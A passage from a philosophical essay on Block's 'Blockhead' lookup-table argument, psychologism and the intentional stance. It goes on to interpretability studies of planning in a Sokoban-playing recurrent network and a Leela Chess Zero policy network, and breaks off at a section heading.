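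The usual objection to behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than dispositions to behave, is that a good actor can behave as if in pain without being in pain. This objection is harder to make against a behavioural definition of intelligence, because nobody can see how an unintelligent actor could pretend perfectly, in every conversation, to be intelligent. Block therefore needed a pretender with no mind at all.

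### The list and the tree

Block imagined a large and clever team, with a very large grant, writing out every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which at least one party talks sense. The list would be finite, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would if her nephew questioned her by teletype.

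The machine stores these strings on tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

In another version, the replies form a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each sentence the judge might open with. Below each reply they list everything the judge might say next, again with one reply to each, and so on. The machine follows the branch that matches the conversation so far. This saves a lot of tape, because strings that begin the same way share one copy of the beginning.

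The tree would still be far too large to build. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's talk takes a hundred sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, vastly more than the number of particles in the universe. Only the judge's fifty sentences vary freely in the tree, so it would end in about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

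### From the machine to psychologism

The machine can respond sensibly to anything anyone types, so it is intelligent according to the definition. But Block thought it plainly had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block concluded that the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and so that psychologism is true.

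The argument also applies to a robot that sees and moves, not just to a machine that types. Suppose the robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. The number of possible pictures at a given resolution is finite, and so is the number of possible sequences of them in a given time. The programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each sequence, and the robot would then act in every situation just as an intelligent person would.

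Block thought the machine's basic fault was that its information processing is of the most elementary sort. He also compared it to a two-way radio, because it passes on other people's thoughts, but he said in a footnote that the fault lies deeper. The machine would be just as stupid if its tapes had come about through a cosmic accident and nobody had ever thought of the replies. A machine built by people can still have intelligence of its own. If engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own however much our parents had to do with it.

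The argument rules out one way of producing behaviour without requiring any particular way, so Block could still count his Martians as intelligent. They might differ from us as one reasoning machine differs from another, if the first reasons directly with the sentences of its own language and the second translates them into a notation that shows their logical form. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny the Martians intelligence because of such a difference. On this view, an investigator who looks inside a system and finds nothing like human thinking has learned little about whether it is intelligent. To overrule the evidence of its behaviour, the investigator has to find a process that is too poor to count as intelligent.

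Block wrote that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles, and that he wished he could say more about what this meant. He defended this by arguing that one can refute a definition of life by showing that it includes paper clips, without having a better definition. This point about definitions is fair, but it leaves an investigator with one clear example of a process that rules out intelligence and no general test for identifying others.

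### The player who relays moves

Another objection was that Block had only given the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block replied with a story about chess. Jones plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, with the black pieces against one and the white pieces against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's move and plays it against the second. He then plays the second grandmaster's answer against the first, and so on, so the grandmasters are playing each other. We think Jones is a genius until we find out how he does it. Block had heard that the story was true, and took it to show that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that a performance can mislead us.

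But Jones would be easy to catch. If either grandmaster went home, or if Jones had to play white in both games, his method would fail. Discovering the method therefore helps us predict how he would do in other games, and someone who cares only about dispositions can accept it as evidence for that reason. Blockhead differs because Block stipulates that no further conversation within the hour would give it away. So we can agree about Jones and still doubt whether the same judgment applies to Blockhead.

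Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compared Jones to a practical security problem that cryptographers call the mafia fraud, in which a cheat impersonates someone by relaying every challenge to that person and relaying the answers back. An examiner can guard against both from the outside, by controlling the conditions of the test.

Block also considered what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He compared this to asking atheists what they would say if they were God. They would have to grant that God existed in that case, but they could still be atheists. Block thought nobody could seriously believe that someone had long ago recorded everything we say and put it in our brains.

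### Too big, and too short-lived

Block answered the objection that no such machine could exist by saying that it only had to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, one imaginable exception refutes the definition. He also argued that physics might allow the machine, because its tapes might fit inside a head if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible. One could shrink the task by holding the conversation in Basic English, which has 850 words, or by only trying to match ordinary people, who get bored and stop listening. A few small trees and some of ELIZA's tricks might be enough to match them.

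Other critics said that the machine could pass only a test whose length its programmers knew in advance. Block replied that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing Test that lasted five hundred years. His critics could say that a person would go on for ever if nothing interfered, whereas the machine would run out of tape. But to spell out what counts as interference, they would have to describe memory, motivation and the mechanisms of language, which are the kind of inner workings that behaviourists wanted to avoid discussing.

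Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, granted that Blockhead was logically possible but tried to show that a short conversation would still expose it. He compared testing a machine to throwing darts. If someone throws a hundred darts at random at a board with a red patch, and seventy-five land in the patch, it probably covers more than half of the board. Similarly, if a judge runs *k* randomly chosen tests and the machine responds sensibly in three quarters of them, the probability that it could handle less than half of all possible conversations is below e^(−*k*/16). That is about one in 500 after a hundred tests and about one in 10²⁷ after a thousand.

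Memorising the answers to a thousand known questions would take little storage. But the machine's makers do not know which questions are coming, so they have to store replies to at least half of all possible conversations of that length, and the number of these grows exponentially with the length. Shieber calculated that the universe could store fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits, even if every volume of the smallest size that physics allows held one bit. English carries about one bit per letter, so there are more possible conversations than that once they reach about 670 letters, or 140 words. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a memorising machine the size of the universe would fail within a minute.

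Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, cut the time further by accounting for how long a reply takes to arrive. Replies stored too far away would arrive too late, which reduces the longest test such a machine could pass to about 27 seconds. If the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, as work on quantum gravity suggests, the maximum is about 18 seconds. A ball one mile in radius that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could only pass a test shorter than six seconds.

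As Shieber acknowledged, these figures don't affect Block's point about the definition. But they make Blockhead a poor reason to distrust a real system that behaves well. If a machine that fits in a building can hold a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject, we know without opening it that it isn't looking up whole conversations. The calculation doesn't rule out Block's hybrid of small trees and tricks, though, because the hybrid isn't designed to cover everything. To detect it, a judge has to find a subject it handles badly.

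Block later found a way to make the lookup table small. In an argument against the theory that visual experience depends on how sensations change as we move, he described someone who is legally blind and so paralysed that they can do little more than blink. Their possible inputs and responses might be so few that someone could program them all into an ordinary laptop. Block traced the form of the argument to a reply he wrote to Dennett in 1995. It challenges any view on which having a mind is a matter of present dispositions to behave, because the patient and the laptop would have the same dispositions. Dennett's account of rich behaviour doesn't answer this challenge, because the patient thinks without behaving richly. Dennett would have to appeal to what the patient could do if the paralysis lifted, which depends on the brain.

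### Dennett's amendment and the particle simulator

Dennett had replied to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati in 1978. He objected that intelligence has to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had said that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion. Dennett proposed adding this condition to the definition, so that an intelligent system would be one that could respond sensibly without such an explosion. Blockhead would then not count as intelligent, because every further sentence multiplies the size of its tape.

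Block first replied that this condition concedes his point, because a definition that says how a system must not produce its replies mentions inner processing, however minimally. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If it only requires a system to put off the combinatorial explosion for long enough, some variant of his machine might meet it. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail it, since our own methods may work only because the problems we face are small.

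His other reply was a new machine. It starts from the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body, and calculates how they move as light from a screen reaches your eyes and your fingers strike the keys. A robot under its control would behave exactly as you would in any situation. There is no explosion, because keeping the robot going for another year just means solving the same equations again. Block assumed Newtonian physics for convenience, and conceded that perhaps no real computer could do the calculation. When you do philosophy, the robot types the same philosophy, but on Block's view the machine is only computing the paths of particles, not doing philosophy.

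Many readers who agree about Blockhead will hesitate over the simulator. Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life is also nothing but cells changing according to a rule, and the intentional stance still works on it. The simulator's numbers must likewise contain a pattern that corresponds to your brain, with states that lead to one another as your thoughts do. On the real-patterns reading, it is hard to see why that pattern shouldn't count. Block called the simulator only "arguably" unintelligent and admitted that he had not completed the case. He made similar claims about machines that would simulate your neurons or your psychology, but Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that such claims went too far.

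The simulator also bears on whether we can list the processes that disqualify a system from being intelligent. The Blockhead example suggested that unintelligent systems which behave well might share a recognisable kind of processing, in which very simple operations are performed on an enormous memory. The simulator instead does heavy calculation on a modest description. If both lack intelligence, as Block thought, they probably share no interesting inner feature.

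Dennett never worried much about Blockhead. Shieber quotes a 1985 paper in which Dennett called Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and complained that philosophers had used it as an excuse for arguing about imaginary counterexamples. This fits his view that a system with rich behaviour must have an orderly way of representing things. Nothing the size of a head could converse freely by lookup, so if a system of that size converses freely, we already know that it works some other way. Block is right that the definition needs an inner condition, but ordinary observation usually shows whether a real system meets it, as Dennett thought.

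### Blaming the behaviour, or accepting the machine

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that Blockhead is unintelligent but denies that its processing is the reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. Block's own replies give this some support. He admitted that the machine could not comment on the latest news unless its programmers kept updating it, and suggested that they might imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard nothing for twenty-five years. But a Crusoe who had just landed would soon start talking about the room he was in, which the typing machine would never do. The objection is weaker against Block's robot, whose list covers everything its senses could deliver. Anyone who makes it must find a flaw in the robot's behaviour too.

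Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, disagrees with Block. In his version, surgeons replace your brain with a computer that runs a huge set of spreadsheets. The computer finds the current state of your senses in the first column, sends your muscles the instruction in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Your body behaves exactly as before. Pelczar holds that what a system thinks depends only on how its outputs depend on its inputs, whatever the wiring in between, so the spreadsheets would have the same beliefs as you. On this view, no discovery about the wiring could overrule an ascription that fits the inputs and outputs. Few philosophers will readily accept this conclusion, but it is consistent, and Block's argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his verdict on the machine.

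### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett shared much of Dennett's outlook but wanted a stricter rule for when we may ascribe beliefs and desires. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he called this rule the unity condition. Under this condition, a system really has goals and thoughts only if they bring together a class of episodes that no single mechanistic generalisation covers.

A thermostat fails this test, because saying that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 covers everything we could explain by saying that it wants the room to be at 68. Bennett thought that a chameleon might fail too. It flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, apparently because it wants to eat. If we then learned that one simple mechanism links the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue, we would naturally say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" An animal passes if it runs, digs, swims or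 keeps still to get food, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. No physiological description picks out just those episodes, and only the animal's interest in food unites them. We can predict that it will go after a rabbit without knowing how it will do so.

Under this condition, evidence from inside a system can defeat the ascription by showing that one simple mechanism lies behind a whole range of behaviour. Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that we lose the right to ascribe a goal when we learn of such a mechanism. Bennett replied that the ascription depends on whether the mechanism exists, not on whether we know of it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want them. Bennett answered that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, nobody has a strong intuition that it wants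 them, and if it responds to many kinds of cue, it satisfies the condition. An animal can meet the condition to a greater or lesser degree, so one that relies on a few mechanisms is a borderline case.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, pointed out that Dennett had said much the same, though not as part of his official position. Dennett had written that evidence for a very simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account". This conceded a good deal, since he held that only the success of the strategy could confirm that a system has a belief. Dennett's brief reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), concentrated on another of Bennett's topics, the relation between purposes and evolution.

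Blockhead is an awkward case for the unity condition. "It types whatever comes next on the tape" is true of every reply and mentions no beliefs. But nobody can use that sentence to predict a reply without the tape, and the conversations on the tape have nothing in common except that one party replies sensibly. Bennett defined a mechanistic generalisation by the kind of stimulus and the kind of movement, and Blockhead's inputs and outputs belong to no such kinds. Blockhead therefore passes the condition as written. To exclude it, Bennett would have to count looking things up as one mechanism, whatever the tape contains.

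### A table that plays perfect chess

Chess players already use a machine of this sort. An endgame tablebase lists every position with a small number of pieces on the board, together with its result under perfect play. The computer that builds it works backwards, first marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. It can also record how many moves each win takes.

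The most widely used set, the Syzygy tables by the programmer Ronald de Man, covers positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions and take up about 18 terabytes. An older set that researchers at Moscow State University computed in 2012 takes up about 140 terabytes, because it stores the exact distance to checkmate. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves, in an ending with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight.

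These numbers are tiny beside Block's because in chess a single entry covers all the games that reach the same position. The best move depends on where the pieces are now and hardly at all on how they got there, whereas Blockhead needs a separate entry for every conversation that might have led up to a remark. Even in chess, each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred, and nobody will list all the positions of a full board.

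A program that plays from the table tries each legal move, looks up the position it leads to and picks the best entry. In the ending of king, bishop and knight against king, White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, and needs at most 33 moves. A spectator who watches the table play will soon say that White is driving the king towards that corner, and will predict the moves quite well on that basis. On the instrumentalist reading, this predictive success is enough for the program to have a plan, however the table was built. In the 549-move ending, even strong players can't tell what most of the moves are for, so ascribing a plan doesn't help them predict anything beyond an eventual win.

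On the real-patterns reading, we can count how many bits a description saves. If White has twenty legal moves, reporting one of them takes about 4.3 bits. The description "it always plays the quickest win" cuts this almost to nothing and has no exceptions, so it states a real pattern, even though nobody can apply it to the long endings without a computer. Driving the king to the corner is also a real pattern, but it has exceptions, because the table abandons this approach whenever something else is quicker. So on this reading the table has a plan in the bishop and knight ending, but only the overall aim of winning in the longest endings.

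Even that aim doesn't fully fit the program. A person who wants to win a drawn ending chooses the moves that are hardest to answer. The table lists all these moves as draws, which gives the program no basis for choosing among them. The Syzygy tables also record the distance to the next capture or pawn move, not to mate, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without either. A program that followed only those numbers would push a pawn instead of mating in three, as long as the push kept the win. Anyone who knows what the tables record can predict both behaviors without watching a game.

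Representationalists would look at what the entries represent. An entry for "mate in 212" carries information about the future and helps to cause the move, so something inside the system is about winning. But the entry does not include where the mate will happen or which pieces will give it. The program represents only the positions one move ahead and a number for each. It has no representation of the corner, so it has no plan to drive the king there. The computer that built the table did represent the mating positions, but it worked through all of them at once and was not trying to win a particular game.

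A defender of psychologism would say that the endgame table, like Blockhead, plans nothing. This holds even though no programmer thought of the moves, since Block had said that tapes produced by accident would be no better. This view can distinguish a player that searches ahead from one that looks up its moves, even if both always make the same move. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the difference by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can give by the number of bits the system takes up. For a plain lookup table, the result falls towards zero as the table grows. For the seven-piece Syzygy tables, it is about 49 divided by 147 trillion, or a third of a trillionth. The much shorter program that generates the tables would score far higher, although it produces the same answers, so the number measures how a system stores its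 answers rather than how good they are.

Real chess engines search ahead, and when the search reaches a position with seven pieces, they read the result from a table. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) applies the Blockhead objection to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it relied on a look-up tree and rules supplied by experts. It finds the objection much less plausible for AlphaGo, which learned to play Go. The objection to Deep Blue seems too harsh, because Deep Blue generated its tree during the game, working out positions that nobody had stored, whereas the whole tree in Block's machine exists before the test begins.

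### Blockhead and language models

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, used Blockhead to argue that researchers must look inside language models. He was responding to a study in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks modelled on psychological tests and concluded that it showed sparks of general intelligence. Grzankowski pointed out that such tests work for children because we know that a child's brain is much like an adult's, and for crows partly because we know something about their evolution and anatomy. We have no comparable knowledge that would let us infer a language model's intelligence from its answers. Blockhead could also be adapted to pass the Microsoft tests, so passing them can't be enough to show intelligence.

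The obvious reply is that GPT-4 can handle requests no one could have scripted. Grzankowski agreed that this matters, but thought Blockhead has two faults and flexibility fixes only one. To illustrate the other, he borrowed an example from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the castaways' messages and starts answering in their place. It learns as it goes, so it isn't following a script, but the meaning of the messages plays no part in how it responds.

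Grzankowski used the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske to explain what responding to meaning would involve. Suppose some state inside an animal reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. If the animal learns to reach up when it is in that state, and learns this because the state goes with fruit, then the state represents fruit and its meaning helps to explain the reaching. The metal strip in a thermostat is similar, but its meaning comes from the designer who put it there. Training might do for a neural network what learning does for the animal. Whether it has done so depends on the network's inner states and how they came to have their effects, so Grzankowski wanted researchers to study them.

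His first illustration is a study by Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model reads, for example, that Mary and John went shopping and that John then handed some milk to someone, and it should supply "Mary" as the next word. By changing the model's inner activity and watching the output, the researchers traced the answer to a small group of components. These work much as a person could, by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. This shows that the model does not depend on having seen the sentence before. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from such findings that it is increasingly hard to regard these models as giant tallies of which words follow which.

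Blockhead gives little support to Grzankowski's case. GPT-2 Small has about 117 million adjustable numbers, and Shieber's arithmetic shows that no system of that size, or even a billion times that size, stores a reply to every conversation. A model could still have memorised a good deal and get by on shallow tricks elsewhere, as in Block's hybrid. Varied tests can expose this, but they may take a long time to reach the subject on which the tricks fail, and examining the mechanism may expose it sooner. The octopus supports a stronger demand than Block's. It would pass his test because it looks nothing up, but it would fail Grzankowski's unless researchers found inner states that it uses because of what they indicate.

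## A Sokoban-playing network whose plans can be read and altered

Grzankowski wanted to know whether a network's inner states have their effects because of what they indicate. Researchers have come close to an answer for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and is about a hundredth the size of GPT-2 Small. Long before a box moves, they can often read off the route the network will push it along, and they can change the route by altering a few numbers inside the network.

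The player in Sokoban moves one square at a time around a small walled grid and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, if that square is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and even a push onto a target can make the level unsolvable if the box then blocks the only way to the other boxes. The general puzzle is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. The levels in these experiments mostly have an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes and four targets, and a game ends after about 120 steps.

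### The case from behaviour

Most programs that plan contain a model of the game's rules and a procedure for searching through possible moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) left both out. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has layers that hold 32 numbers for every square of the grid and carry them over from one move to the next. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It learned only by playing, with a small penalty for each step, a reward for each box it put on a target and a much larger reward for finishing the puzzle. Training adjusted its weights to earn more reward.

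The team asked whether a definition of planning ought to exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They took a "behaviourist approach", which looks only at what the network does. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little experience and do better when it has longer to think. The DRC network solved 99 per cent of the ordinary test levels, and did only slightly worse with seven boxes than with four. To test the effect of thinking time, they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a game. It then solved about 5 per cent more of a harder set of levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

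In 2019 this was the whole case for saying that the network plans. It followed the pattern of the intentional stance, since anyone who ascribed planning to the network would have expected extra time to help. But a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might also need several rounds of computation to give its best answer, and these tests could not exclude that.

### Arrows on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a DRC network they had trained themselves. Each layer keeps a set of numbers for every square, so they thought the network might store its plan square by square. For each square, they looked for information about whether the agent, the figure the network moves, would step onto it before the game ended and, if so, from which direction. They also looked for information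 about whether a box would leave the square and, if so, in which direction. The correct answers depend on what the network goes on to do, so the researchers could only fill them in after each game.

Each probe took the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square and output "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". The researchers scored the probes with a measure called F1, which is 1 if a probe finds every true case of an answer and never gives that answer wrongly. In the middle layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions, and the agent probe scored about 0.82. The researchers also trained probes on the board itself instead of the network's activity. Even with a patch of nine squares as input, the box probe trained on the board scored only about 0.4, while one trained on the network's activity for the same patch scored about 0.93. So the network had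 already worked out most of where the boxes would go.

They also tested whether the network stores a list of its upcoming moves, such as left, left, up. Probes that used a whole layer to predict the move one to ten steps ahead did only a little better than probes that used the board. The network seems to store its plan as a map with arrows, which fits the view of those representationalists who think beliefs are more like maps than sentences.

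The researchers drew the probes' outputs on the board after each round of computation, so they could watch plans form. Lines of arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. The network also revised its plans. In one level it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and its target, but within a few rounds it switched to a longer route. When two planned routes ended at the same target, it moved one of them to another target. If the researchers added a wall across a planned route during the game, new arrows went round it, but when they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the network sometimes kept the old one. It formed routes even on boards with no agent, where it could not move anything.

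The researchers designed these boards to make the plans easy to see, so the examples do not show how often the network revises a plan in ordinary play. But on average over a thousand games, while the network stood still for five steps, its arrows became steadily better predictions of what it would later do. This also explains the 2019 result by showing what the network did with the extra time.

### Sending the box another way

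To find out whether the network uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Left alone, the network took the short path. The researchers then edited its activity by adding the direction *w* that a probe had learned for an answer to the numbers *g* at a square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*.

They added "never" along the short path and an arrow at the first square of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the network solved the level by the long path in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random directions of the same size. In another 200 levels they tried to send a box by a longer route, which worked in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.1 per cent for random edits. Probes showed that the network's arrows now traced the long route, although the researchers had marked only its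 beginning.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, set a harder test, using standard difficult levels. Their probes could predict the movements of boxes up to fifty steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They edited the activity *h* by the smallest amount that would raise the reading of a probe with direction *p* to a chosen level α:

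*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) × max(0, α − *h*·*p*).

Editing a box's arrow changed its next push as intended only about half the time. Edits that would have led to an obvious dead end tended to fail. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when a case counted as a success if at least one of the three other directions worked without such a dead end. Edits to the agent's own arrows rarely worked, probably because the agent mostly goes where the plan for the boxes requires.

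### A box, a target and two routes

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of these 96 channels, which they called path channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Wiping what the path channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the success rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

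A simplified version of one of their levels shows how the network uses these channels. Squares are written as (row, column), counted from the top left. A box stands at (2, 2) in an open room, and its target is at (4, 4). The box can reach the target in four pushes by going down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

The network starts at both ends of each route. Learned weights that respond to the picture of the board switch on the "down" and "right" channels at the box's square. They also switch on the channel for the last push of each route, which is "right" at (4, 3) and "down" at (3, 4).

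The network then extends the routes using kernels, which are small grids of weights through which a layer combines the numbers at a square with those of its neighbours. Some kernels, which the researchers called plan extension kernels, copy an arrow one square further along its own direction. "Down" spreads from (2, 2) to (3, 2), and "right" spreads from (2, 2) to (2, 3). Other kernels work backwards from the target and put "right" at (4, 2) and "down" at (2, 4). Weaker kernels turn corners, joining the "down" at (3, 2) to the "right" at (4, 2). Other parts of the network add negative numbers where a line would otherwise run on through the target or into a wall.

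Both routes are now complete, and they conflict only at (2, 2), because the box can't leave its square in two directions. At each square, the channels for different directions subtract from one another, so whichever is slightly stronger grows and the other fades. Each channel also reinforces itself, and "down" does this more strongly than "right", so the box goes down first. In the researchers' level, the network settled this while computing its second move. The agent's channels copy the box's route one square higher, since the agent has to stand above the box to push it down.

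If we put a wall at (4, 3), the route along the bottom should fail. The wall produces negative numbers, and the same kernels that extended the route carry them back along it. This weakens "down" at the box's square, so the box should go right instead. The researchers saw the network abandon a dead-end route this way on a larger board. When they replaced the negative numbers at the wall with positive ones, the network kept a plan that ran through the wall.

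The researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and this kind of competition in four other networks that they trained separately. The network sometimes works on one box, then another, then the first again, to save steps, and the researchers do not know what makes it switch.

### What the inner findings added

A spectator who knew none of these findings could predict the network's play quite well by assuming that it wants its boxes on the targets and will take short routes without trapping itself. So the findings have to be judged by what they add to that assumption.

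Reading this network's inner activity may not always improve forecasts of what it will do. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to predict an agent's next five moves exactly, with and without access to its inner state. Seeing the plans made predictions much more accurate for agents with a built-in planning procedure, but the result for DRC was less clear. They also pointed out that inner activity may help a forecaster for a reason unrelated to plans, because it can describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

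The detailed findings did lead to specific new predictions, however. The simplest is that, in the level with two equal routes, someone who can read the channels can tell which one the network will take before the box moves, while a spectator can only guess. By the compression measure in *Real Patterns*, this saves one bit. The findings also let one predict what removes the preference. When the researchers deleted the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

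A second prediction concerns where the network will fail. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a reward at once but closes the corridor, so a good planner would move that box aside. If the network has to build its plan backward from the far end, it should close the corridor by mistake when it has too little time, and should need more time for longer corridors. The network solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridors were two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when they were fourteen squares long. In a similar set of 200 levels, it solved none unaided, but adding an arrow that led the agent into the corridor let it solve levels without waiting.

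The findings also helped explain why the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it does this to gain time for planning. If so, its plan should be poor when a circle begins and improve unusually fast during it, and the researchers found both. It should also circle less if it has already had time to plan, and forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the circles.

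Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) noticed that nothing in the path channels records how long a route is. The network favours short routes because their two ends meet sooner. The most surprising prediction was therefore that the network could be made to choose a longer route over a shorter one, contrary to what a spectator would assume. To test this, they built a level with one route of thirteen squares and another of seven, and started the network with all but two squares of each route already drawn. It took the longer route, because that line of arrows reached the target with higher activity. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it took the short one.

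The researchers also explained that the network fails on boards much larger than those it trained on because arrows fade as a line of them gets longer. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and update the arrows by 1.2, the network solved winding levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had previously failed at 16 by 16.

### Which stance gets the credit

For an instrumentalist, it matters whether these predictions count as successes for the intentional stance. Some clearly don't, because they are design-stance predictions. Knowing what a rational player ought to do wouldn't let anyone predict that the network favours "down" over "right", or that its arrows fade on a large board.

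The circling is a clearer success for the intentional stance. Saying that the network is playing for time explains its behavior in ordinary terms of beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will stand still if doing so carries little penalty. Researchers arrived at this explanation by thinking about what goes on inside the network, but someone who watched the games patiently might have guessed it.

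The edited routes are harder to classify. Suppose a chess programmer finds the number that a program uses for the value of its queen and lowers it below the value of a knight. Finding the number takes knowledge of the design, but an opponent who hears only that the program now values a knight above its queen can predict that it will offer to trade its queen for a knight. Similarly, researchers needed probes to find out which change in activity would put an arrow on the board, but anyone who knows that the network now plans to push the box to the right can predict that the agent will walk round to the left side of the box, push it along the longer route and still finish the level. This prediction rests on the content of the plan and the assumption that the network will act on it sensibly. The instrumentalist can count this as a success for the intentional stance, because the stance predicts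 what follows from a plan, however the system came to have it.

The failed edits count as evidence too, if the successful ones do. On the hard levels, an edit to a box's arrow often had no effect if the push led to a dead end, and the network usually went back to a better plan when the editing stopped. Someone who takes the intentional stance might say that the network saw that the new plan was bad and rejected it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggested instead that the network may have malfunctioned because they had changed the numbers at only one square, which contradicted the old plan still held at the other squares. An experiment that redraws the whole route consistently could help distinguish the two explanations. If the network still doesn't follow a route that leads to a dead end, rejection looks more likely. If it does follow the route, the earlier failures probably came from the incomplete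 edit.

An instrumentalist who counts success under editing as part of what makes a plan ascription good lets facts about the inside of a system affect which ascriptions are best. A Sokoban version of Blockhead, with a table of the network's moves, would play exactly as the network does but would have no arrows to edit. The ascription would therefore be better for the network than for the table, although they make the same moves on every board. An instrumentalist can avoid this result by saying that an edited network is a different machine and that only unedited play counts. Defenders of the real-patterns reading face the same choice, because they have to decide whether an edited state is one of the circumstances in which a system's dispositions matter.

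The thirteen-square route shows why this choice matters. On ordinary boards, "it prefers the shorter route" and "it takes whichever route joins up first" nearly always predict the same pushes, because a short route usually joins up first. An instrumentalist who considers only ordinary play therefore has little reason to give up the first description, which is simpler and easier to use. But when someone draws most of a long route in advance, the two descriptions predict different pushes, and only the second is right. An instrumentalist who also counts edits has a reason to stop saying that the network prefers the shorter route.

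## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes plays another move

The Sokoban network usually pushes its boxes along the routes that researchers can read inside it. Researchers have also found lookahead in a chess network, but the move it makes can differ from the line it works out. The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. The full engine runs a search program that tries out moves and replies and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. The experiments study the policy network alone, without the search. It passes a position once through fifteen layers and gives every legal move a probability. Its move is the most probable one.

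The policy network has about 100 million adjustable numbers and was trained to match the moves on which an earlier search had spent most of its effort. A bot that uses a slightly smaller version without search has ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Unlike an endgame tablebase, the network has no stored answers to look up, but its strong play in a single pass doesn't show that it looks ahead. It might have learned many rules of thumb that use only the current position, such as that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed.

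### Two moves into the future

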